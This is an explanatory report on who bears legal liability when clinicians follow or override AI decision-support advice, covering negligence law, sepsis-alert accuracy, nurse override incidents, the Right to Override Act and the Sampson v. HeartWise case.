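# Clinicians, AI decision support and blame: who is responsible when the advice is followed or overruled

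## How AI advice reaches clinicians, and who can be held liable for harm

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. Simple versions follow fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Newer ones use machine learning. Developers train a statistical model on the records or images of past patients, and the model estimates what is wrong with a new patient or which treatment would help. In most of these systems, a doctor or nurse still makes the final decision and is accountable for the result.

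A clinician may harm a patient by following wrong AI advice or by overriding (deciding to act against) right advice. If a hospital expects clinicians to use the software but leaves them answerable for harm in both cases, they are in a double bind. Its severity depends partly on the form the advice takes and partly on the liability rules.

### Alerts, scores, recommendations and actions

An alert draws a clinician's attention to something and leaves the clinician to decide how to respond. In an example from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s January 2026 guidance on decision support software, a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin, and the software flags that the patient's potassium is low.

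A risk score estimates how likely an event is. One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for the team to consider when planning the operation. A score doesn't include an instruction, but it becomes an alert once a hospital sets a threshold for what counts as high. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* uses a teaching case in which a tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reaches 25%. The alert looks like a call to act, even though the model estimates a 75% chance of no sepsis for a patient exactly at the threshold.

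*Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a diabetes system that reads a patient's coded electronic data and recommends starting insulin. The doctor, who has talked to the patient and knows what the patient wants, can accept the recommendation or make a different decision.

When the software takes an action itself, no clinician decides the individual case. Health Education England, then the training body for the National Health Service (NHS), gave the example of AI that triages referrals, where a patient's place in the queue would depend on an output no clinician had reviewed. In guidance last reviewed in 2023, it said it was unclear how existing law would apply.

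Developers have good reasons to build software that recommends and leaves the decision to a clinician. US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, on four conditions that the FDA sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a professional's judgement, not replace it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. A tool that reads scans therefore remains a device. So does one meant for urgent decisions, because the FDA considers that a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. In Britain too, Lawton and colleagues note, a product positioned as support is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one positioned as diagnostic, and NHS guidance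 in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that companies could lower their litigation risk by presenting AI tools as an adjunct to independent medical judgement.

All of this assumes that the clinician actually reviews the output, and automation bias is a well-known reason to doubt this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links the bias to time pressure and heavy workload. It also notes that hospitals often adopt AI to reduce workload, but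 clinicians only get that benefit if they check the output less carefully.

### What a patient has to prove

A patient who wants compensation from a clinician usually sues for negligence, which has four elements. The clinician must have owed the patient a duty of care, which is rarely in doubt once treatment has begun. The clinician must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. The patient must have been injured, and the breach must have caused the injury.

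Suppose a doctor starts a patient on insulin because the software advised it, and the patient collapses with dangerously low blood sugar. The doctor's duty of care and the harm to the patient are clear. The two sides will dispute whether a careful doctor would have prescribed insulin to this patient, and whether the patient would have collapsed without it. In England, the claimant must prove their case on both points on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*).

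A doctor can be wrong without being negligent. The leading English case, *Bolam* (1957), concerned a man severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had used neither relaxant drugs nor restraint. Doctors differed at the time on whether to use those precautions, and the hospital won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what its doctors had done. *Bolitho* (1997) added that such opinion must also be logically defensible. According to Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), American courts make a similar comparison, generally asking what other specialists would have done.

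The comparison with colleagues rests on a weighing of risks. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which failing to take a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. In an invented example, a confirmatory blood test costs £20 and skipping it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £100,000 injury. P × L is then £100, so a careful doctor orders the test. Berz doubts that the formula helps much with AI. Applying it requires knowing P for the individual patient, and a clinician using an opaque model usually knows at best how often it errs across a whole test population.

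Under the standard of care, a patient suing an American physician has to show that the decision to follow or depart from an AI model's advice was unreasonable. Mello and Guha think this is hard to prove, because a model may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, and the physician may have had no way of knowing which group this patient belonged to. Berz concludes that doctors in England currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, even those of a system more accurate than the average doctor. A claimant would need to show that the system's superiority was decisive for the particular patient and when compared with the particular doctor's skill, and Berz thinks claimants will rarely manage that.

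She would expect doctors to give a reason for departing from a tool's advice if the tool is lawfully in use, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and they can see in clinical terms why it produced that advice. Unease would not be reason enough. No court has adopted this proposal as a test for AI, but English judges already use NICE guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice and look for an explanation when a doctor departs from them. An endorsement could therefore make an override harder to defend without any change in the law.

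### Suing the hospital or the maker

A patient may also be able to sue the clinician's employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of its staff even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. This gives the patient a defendant with money, and often means the clinician does not have to pay the damages. But as Lawton and colleagues stress, the patient must first establish that the employee was at fault, so the employer's liability still depends on a finding against the clinician.

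A hospital can itself be negligent, because it also owes the patient a duty of care. Lawton and colleagues give the example of poor training on a new system. Mello and Guha describe an American case, *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. A claim against the hospital for its own negligence seems natural in many AI cases, because the hospital chooses the tool, sets the alert threshold and decides how many nurses will be on the ward to respond. But the patient has to find out about those decisions and link one of them to the injury, whereas the clinician's decision is written in the notes.

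A product liability claim is brought against the maker and concerns a defect in the product. Such claims are difficult under the British statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which predates modern software. According to Lawton and colleagues, a program supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Act. Where there is hardware, a court assesses the defect as of the date of supply, which leaves out later updates and anything the model has learned since. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the European directive behind the Act has been replaced by Directive 2024/2853, which covers software makers. Britain, outside the EU, keeps the older law unless it reforms it separately.

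American plaintiffs face different obstacles. Courts have hesitated to treat intangible software as a product, and federal law blocks some state-court claims over devices that the FDA has cleared. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injury from software, medical and otherwise. They found that plaintiffs struggled when they could not name a specific design defect, since they had to show how and why the software made an error, not only that it made one. A court did uphold a claim in *Lowe v. Cerner*, which concerned a drug-management program whose screen layout led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. A plaintiff can point to a misleading screen, but not to anything comparable in a neural network that underestimates one patient's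 risk.

Mello and Guha acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Few claims about medical software have led to a judgment, even fewer concern AI, and courts have not yet clearly distinguished AI from ordinary programs.

American law also has the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the manufacturer of a prescription drug has a duty to warn the prescribing doctor, not the patient. Once the manufacturer has told the doctor about the risks, it has met this duty, and the doctor is responsible for weighing them and informing the patient. *AI in Radiology* (2024) describes the same doctrine protecting the makers of medical devices. The doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient may still claim that the design itself was defective, though that claim faces the difficulties just described.

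*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) traces the doctrine to the assumptions that the physician is trained to translate a general warning into a judgement about the individual patient, and that manufacturers had no practical way to warn patients directly. The paper argues that the first assumption can be backwards for generative AI, because a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect when a language model's fluent account rests on invented evidence. A doctor who reads that a drug causes bleeding in 2% of patients can watch for bleeding, but a warning that the software is sometimes wrong gives the doctor nothing in particular to watch for. *Beyond Automation* (2026) cautions that the doctrine is at most an analogy outside the United States, but other countries reach a similar result by other means. In a 2018 notification described in *Legal liability of physicians and new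 governance in the AI era* (2026), Japan's health ministry classed medical AI as a tool and left final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician.

### The double bind in four cells

If the AI's advice is either right or wrong, and the clinician either follows or overrides it, there are four possibilities.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | The patient gets the right care. | **Harm.** The accusation: the clinician disregarded sound advice without a good reason. |
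| **AI is wrong** | **Harm.** The accusation: the clinician relied on the output without checking it against the other evidence. | The clinician catches the error and the patient is spared. |

The table is a simplification, because a clinician can reject bad advice and then do something equally bad, and some patients come to harm under perfect care. But it shows that the two harmful cells call for opposite habits. A doctor who defers more will override good advice less often but follow bad advice more often, and a doctor who trusts the software less will do the reverse. Nobody at the bedside knows whether the advice is good. That becomes clear later, often because the patient has been harmed.

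The Japanese paper gives a hypothetical case for the lower left cell. A physician suspects an abnormality on a scan, the AI reports none, and the physician withdraws the finding to match the AI. In Berz's example, the doctor has no suspicion to begin with. A tool for detecting early neurological tumours misses one, the doctor investigates no further, and the damage is irreversible by the time the tumour is found. Berz would start from the position that a doctor who relied on a tool endorsed by NICE acted reasonably. That protection weakens if the doctor used the tool outside its intended scope or ignored symptoms that contradicted it. Where the stakes are grave, the doctor may also be obliged to look further simply because the tool gives no visible reason for its output.

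In the upper right cell, the doctor's reason matters, and so does whether it can still be found. Berz reads English case law as allowing a court to draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. A clinician who overrides an alert for a good reason but doesn't record it may struggle to show that reason later.

In principle, a clinician who decided reasonably is not liable for harm to the patient, whether they followed the AI's advice or overruled it. Clinicians still risk blame either way to the extent that courts, juries and employers judge the decision by its outcome, or that nobody can say beforehand what a reasonable response to a given output would be. Researchers have used mock trials to test how juries judge these decisions.

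### Why blame settles on the clinician

Before AI was common in hospitals, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control. The title of Elish (2019), *Moral Crumple Zones*, refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator can protect the technology in a similar way.

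One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators' instruments gave no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator, and they misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Later inquiries found that the control room was badly designed and that management had let a known fault persist. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots who had spent most of their hours monitoring it. They reacted wrongly, and 228 people died. American news reports led with the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors,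 though not yet on that aircraft.

Elish also describes a medical case in which the blame fell on the manufacturer, not the technicians. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had already assigned the fault by the time the public heard of it. Clinicians who use decision support usually have the patient in front of them and other evidence available, so it is easier to say afterwards that they should have known.

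This evidence comes from a handful of accidents, chosen to illustrate an idea and studied largely through press coverage. They show that the pattern occurs, and the Therac-25 case shows that it is not inevitable, but they cannot show how common it is. Elish also says that her subject is public blame, not legal liability, though she expects public blame to affect legal liability.

Lawton and colleagues, a group of clinicians, computer scientists and a lawyer, make the legal half of the argument. They call the clinician a "liability sink" because, as a heat sink draws heat out of a machine, the clinician draws off legal liability for errors that he or she had no real power to prevent. In their diabetes example, the doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for patients of some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make the doctor doubt a sound judgement. They also add the claimant's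 point of view to Elish's account. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence and a simpler proof of causation than a claim against the developer, and vicarious liability provides a defendant who can pay. A doctor found liable can in theory seek a contribution from the developer, but would have to prove the developer's liability, and the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

This is a persuasive account of incentives under English law, but it is based on legal rules, with no data on who has been sued. Because the employer often pays the damages, the clinician is mostly left with the finding of fault and the distress that goes with it. Lawton and colleagues cite depression and even suicide among clinicians involved in safety incidents.

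Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers discussed the mental demands of the doctor's position in a viewpoint article in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2025. According to the McCombs School of Business's *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), they predicted that liability will fall on whomever society considers at fault, which leaves physicians with an unrealistic duty to know when to trust the AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine, in *Rx*, quotes Myers calling the burden "immense, almost superhuman", and describes two errors the doctor must avoid, relying on wrong guidance and under-using right guidance, which are the harmful cells of the table. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want hospitals to take on more of this burden by providing checklists for evaluating AI output, simulation training, and records of how each tool's advice turned out, without which doctors have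 little way of learning when to trust the software.

The article is commentary, and its warning that the pressure will cause burnout and further errors is a forecast. Its claim about public opinion has firmer support. Khullar and colleagues surveyed physicians and the US public about errors in care delivered with AI, and found that 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of physicians would hold the physician responsible. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor liable (43.8% against 32.9%) and the healthcare organisation (29.2% against 22.6%). The public's figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have blamed more than one party, and those who blamed the physician did not necessarily absolve the vendor.

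## Sepsis alerts: pressure on nurses and doctors to act on the AI

Sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, affects about 1.7 million Americans each year and kills up to 270,000, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026). Treatment works best early, when the signs are still easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. Many American hospitals therefore run software that checks every patient for sepsis, and some expect staff to begin a standard protocol when it raises an alert. A nurse at one of these hospitals who doubts an alert has to depart from procedure to disregard it, sometimes against a supervisor's instruction.

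### From a score to a compliance record

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, makes one of the most widely used sepsis tools. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, based on information such as age, laboratory results, vital signs and nurses' assessments. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

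The score threshold for an alert varies between health systems. Wong and colleagues worked out the threshold that each of four systems would need to catch 60% of its sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A lower threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms.

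*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes several forms the alert can take. Often it is a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before doing anything else in the record. It may link to a prepared set of orders, or let a nurse page a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse (the nurse running the shift) to the bedside. The usual sepsis protocol consists of a blood test for lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen), blood cultures to look for bacteria, rapid antibiotics and intravenous fluids.

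The software can also record how staff respond. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a different sepsis tool, asks clinicians to enter an evaluation of each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that they did so for 89% of alerts, 53% within one hour and 73% within three. Hospitals separately track how often they complete the sepsis protocol, under the federal quality measure SEP-1. A case study on the American Hospital Association's website, *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI*, credits a triage tool called KATE and a nurse-led protocol with raising the hospital's rate from 54% to 90%. The case study is partly advertising, since it features KATE's maker, Mednition, but it shows that hospitals treat compliance as an achievement.

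The SEP-1 measure covers only patients diagnosed with sepsis. A hospital's rate therefore falls when a nurse overrides a correct alert and treatment starts late, but not when a nurse follows a false alert and a patient without sepsis gets unnecessary antibiotics. This gives a hospital that manages staff by its SEP-1 rate a reason to discourage overrides, even where some of them would be right.

### Adam Hart and the dialysis patient

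Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was caring for a newly arrived patient when the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluids straight away. Hart found that she was on dialysis, which meant her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid. He raised this with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. A physician then intervened and the patient received a slow infusion instead, according to the Associated Press account carried by Euronews, *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025).

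Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives a more detailed account. The patient was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, and refused when the charge nurse insisted. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume, "instead of fluids". In both reports the nurse objected, his supervisor told him to go ahead and a doctor changed the treatment, but the reports differ on whether the patient received any fluid. Both appear to rely on Hart's memory. The hospital would not discuss the case, but a spokesperson said it regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

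Neither report establishes that the alert was wrong, and the woman may well have had sepsis. Hart objected to the fluids, and that objection would have been just as strong if the prediction was correct, so a more accurate model would not have prevented this dispute. When a hospital attaches a fixed treatment to a prediction, even an accurate prediction can lead to bad advice for a particular patient.

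Hart could object, but only a doctor could change the order, and one happened to be within earshot. No harm followed, so no court had to decide who was liable. If Hart had given the fluids and the patient's lungs had filled, a lawyer could have pointed out that he had seen the catheter and understood the danger. The protocol and the charge nurse's instruction would have helped his defence, though a careful nurse does not carry out an order he or she knows is dangerous. If he had refused with no doctor nearby and the patient had died of untreated sepsis, the record would have shown that he disobeyed both the alert and the protocol. In either case, the hospital could have been liable for any negligence by Hart, and perhaps for its own if the protocol made no exception for dialysis patients.

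### Melissa Beebe and the leukaemia patient

In 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the *Wall Street Journal* about a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review summarises the report in *Nurses vs. AI*. Beebe believed the software had not allowed for her patient's leukaemia, which can itself cause abnormal blood counts. She said the rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts. She drew the patient's blood, although this put him at risk of infection and added to his costs, and the test was negative.

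UC Davis described its rules differently. It said the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses who strongly disagreed should use their judgement and contact the physician. It said it would discipline a nurse for an override only if the override was "blatantly against standards of care". Both descriptions may be sincere. A nurse who has to contact a doctor before departing from a recommendation may reasonably experience it as a rule. She also has to guess whether managers would consider a mistake blatant.

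The negative result fits Beebe's judgement but does not show the hospital was wrong to want the test. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, so a missed infection could have killed this patient, and a blood draw is a small intervention. A careful clinician might order one even when sepsis is unlikely. The argument for compliance is much stronger here than in Hart's case, where the protocol called for something that could itself have killed the patient.

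By following the alert, Beebe risked giving the patient an infection from an unnecessary procedure. She could have cited the protocol in her defense if that had happened, but she would have had to explain a harmful override herself, to her employer as well as to a court. Complying is therefore safer for a nurse in that position, whatever she thinks is best for the patient.

### How often the alerts are right

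The first version of Epic's model did badly when outside researchers tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Of the 843 patients it caught, 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

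Epic rejected the study's conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. It also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

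The second version is clearly better. A common measure of such models is the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the first version scored 0.63 in the Michigan study. In the 2026 study of 227,091 hospital encounters, Wong and colleagues found that the second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first at all four health systems.

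False alarms remain common because sepsis is rare. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area without showing staff the scores. Their results can be worked through at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
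|---|---|---|
| **Hospitalisations** | 1,049 | 30,902 |
| **Flagged** | 650 (62%) | about 3,830 (12.4%) |
| **Not flagged** | 399 | about 27,070 |

The software raised about six false alarms for every true one (3,830 to 650), so 85.5% of its positive flags were wrong (the false discovery rate). Only 1.5% of its negative results were wrong (the false omission rate), but these were 399 patients with sepsis whom it did not flag in time. Hwang (2024), in a nurses' union magazine, quotes a nurse who had sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis warning ever going off.

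This calculation counts each hospital stay once, whereas the software can flag the same patient repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, about 4% of the alerts were correct, which means 24 false alerts for every true one. If a nurse needed five minutes to check each alert, finding one true case would take 25 checks, or just over two hours. Wong and colleagues reached a similar figure at their four health systems, where staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours.

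Clinicians who receive many false alarms start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. Hospitals often respond by muting further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this but note that it can't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it reduced the area under the curve from 0.62, their figure for individual predictions, to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then hides the later, useful alert. The hospitals in the study used the standard version of the model, and adjusting it to local patients would probably help. But the result means that a hospital can't assume fewer alerts make the system safer.

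TREWS shows that a different design can do better. Across 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals, it produced 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The model accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis, which Beebe suspected her hospital's software failed to do. At one hospital, it also waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting, a change made in response to clinicians' comments. The 38% is not directly comparable with the figures for Epic's model, because it depends on clinicians' own judgement, while the Epic studies applied fixed criteria to patient records.

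Those fixed criteria count a patient as having suspected infection only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, which are the same steps an alert prompts. If staff comply with a false alert and the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the record may show a correctly predicted case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests the effect was small, but those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

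### The hospitals' case for compliance

Hospitals press staff to respond because delay is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research associating each hour of delayed treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, and the study of medical trainees cites a figure of about 8%. Neither number precisely measures the effect of an hour's delay, because the severity and complexity of a case can affect both how quickly patients are treated and how often they die. Still, a nurse who waits to be certain may be putting the patient's life at serious risk.

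There is also evidence that alerts help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the following four weeks, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. A trial in Thailand found a smaller gain in speed. With alerts, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% under usual care.

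The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on speed. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* reports a 17% fall in sepsis deaths after two emergency departments introduced an AI tool. However, the researchers compared 705 days before the change with 145 days after it, and other things may also have changed between the two periods. In the TREWS research, patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, but clinicians may confirm sooner when the case is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival.

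All these studies support having alerts and reviewing them quickly. None compares a hospital that lets nurses override an alert with one that does not. With six false alarms for every true one, it can make sense to examine all seven patients promptly, but not to give all seven a large volume of fluid. A rule requiring someone to assess the patient within a set time would provide much of the benefit hospitals want, and would have allowed Hart to do what he did without defying anyone.

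Evaluating every alert takes time, which is scarce on a short-staffed ward. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. He said this drew nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously.

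### What employers and colleagues expect

The two incidents show that pressure to comply exists, but not how common it is. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and Becker's Hospital Review reported the results in 2023. Of the nurses surveyed, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that 24%, 31% said they were not allowed to override the software, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 17% could override it themselves. So about one in six of all the nurses surveyed had faced such a prompt and could not override it without permission, if at all. The union campaigns against the way hospitals use AI, and its respondents may have been unusually critical, so the figure is at best a rough guide.

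More recent surveys describe employers who introduce AI with little explanation. In Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026), only 8% of nurses said their employer had communicated a clear AI plan for their role, and one in five said that tools simply appeared. HLTH (2026), covering the same survey of 2,240 nurses, reports that regular AI use rose from about 15% to 44% in a year and that 46% had received no AI training in the previous 12 months. A separate survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026), found that 19% believed nurses had a real say in choosing the tools. These figures do not show how many employers require nurses to use AI or monitor whether they do, but they suggest that many nurses would struggle to state their employer's policy on overrides. Beebe's disagreement with UC Davis shows how that uncertainty can matter.

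Colleagues can also put pressure on clinicians not to use AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a fictional doctor who recommends a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of the story. On a seven-point scale, the doctor scored 5.99 for competence when the story did not mention AI, 4.94 when the doctor used generative AI only to check a decision, and 3.71 when it was the main tool for the decision. The same participants considered generative AI useful for making accurate assessments, so they seem to have marked the doctor down for needing help rather than for choosing a bad tool.

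Members of the public react similarly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 points with no mention of AI and 3.66 when the doctor used it for diagnosis.

A clinician whose hospital promotes generative AI may therefore lose standing with colleagues by using it as intended. However, the Johns Hopkins experiment involved volunteers at one health system and an invented doctor they would never have to work with. The doctor had also apparently chosen to use the tool. Colleagues are less likely to think badly of a nurse for answering a sepsis alert that everyone on the ward has to answer. The risk to a nurse's reputation probably comes from overriding the alert. Beebe told Scientific American that when she and other nurses questioned a different monitoring device, managers seemed to see them as resistant to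 technology.

### Protection for clinicians who override

That device was the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health introduced in a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used a right in the union's contract to demand a formal discussion with managers before the launch. Nurses asked how quickly they were expected to respond to alerts, and she says they got few clear answers. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot of about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The contractual right to a discussion does not protect a nurse who ignores an alert during a shift.

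The union demands, among other things, protection from discipline for overriding automated advice. The *Right to Override Act*, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate with Senator Richard Blumenthal on 9 October 2025, would provide it. The bill went to the Senate's health committee and is not law. According to LegisTrack's summary of the bill, employers could not punish health professionals for overriding AI decision support while caring for patients. Employers would also have to adopt policies that allow timely overrides and let clinicians report problems with the software. Under such a law, a hospital could still have a sepsis protocol, but it could not discipline a nurse in Beebe's position merely for departing from it on her clinical judgement.

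The bill would offer less protection against lawsuits. The congress.wiki analysis *Right to Override Act* notes that records of overrides could still be disclosed in malpractice and negligence cases. A nurse who overrode a correct alert might therefore keep her job but later have the hospital's log of her decision used against her in a patient's lawsuit.

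## Sampson v. HeartWise: a court case over heart-screening software

*Sampson v. HeartWise*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided on 26 May 2023, is one of the few lawsuits over clinical software to reach a written judgment. A 29-year-old man died of a heart condition weeks after a screening report described his heart ultrasound data as normal. His widow sued the software company, the clinic and the clinic's two doctors. The court decided which of her claims could continue, but not whether anyone had been careless.

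### How the clinic and the company divided the work

The facts come from the court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, reproduced by FindLaw. Joshua Sampson's father died in December 2014, aged 56, of right ventricular dysplasia, a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a HeartWise clinic. The only one nearby was Isaac Health in Albertville, which belonged to two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. Isaac Health licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

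Sampson had the tests on 21 August 2015. The clinic's ultrasonographer scanned and measured his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The clinic sent HeartWise the measurements but, as far as Saylor knew, not the images. HeartWise's staff entered the numbers into software that compared them with set protocols and labelled each test result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at the company reviewed the report before it went back to Albertville.

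Saylor then reviewed the findings. He had read Sampson's electrocardiogram (ECG) himself, and the report listed it as normal, "interpreted by medical provider". The report also listed the ultrasound data as normal, but Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. "Normal" therefore meant that a doctor had found nothing wrong on the ECG tracing, but only that the ultrasound measurements fell within a range.

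On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, Sampson said this meant he was healthy and could go on and live his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. Sampson collapsed on 5 October while working on a construction project at home and died the same day. A private autopsy found that he died of an irregular heartbeat caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital thickening of the heart muscle.

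This was not the condition that had killed his father. The ultrasound was also a poor way to look for that condition, because it did not examine the right ventricle.

### What the court decided

Alicia Sampson, the widow, sued for wrongful death in 2017, alleging negligence and fraud. In September 2022, four days before the trial date, the trial judge granted summary judgment to every defendant on both claims. Summary judgment ends a claim without a trial when the judge finds that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The Supreme Court reversed half of that decision.

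| | HeartWise (the company) | Isaac Health (the clinic) and its doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | Claim fails | Claim continues |
| **Fraud** | Claim continues | Claim against the clinic fails; the widow made none against the doctors |

The negligence claim against the clinic and doctors continued for a procedural reason. The defendants had asked for summary judgment only on fraud, and they stated in one filing that it did not address negligence. The Supreme Court held that a judge cannot grant summary judgment on a claim when no defendant has asked for it, because the plaintiff has had no notice that she needs to defend the claim. Two of the nine justices would have let the judgment stand because Alicia Sampson had not first asked the trial judge to correct the mistake.

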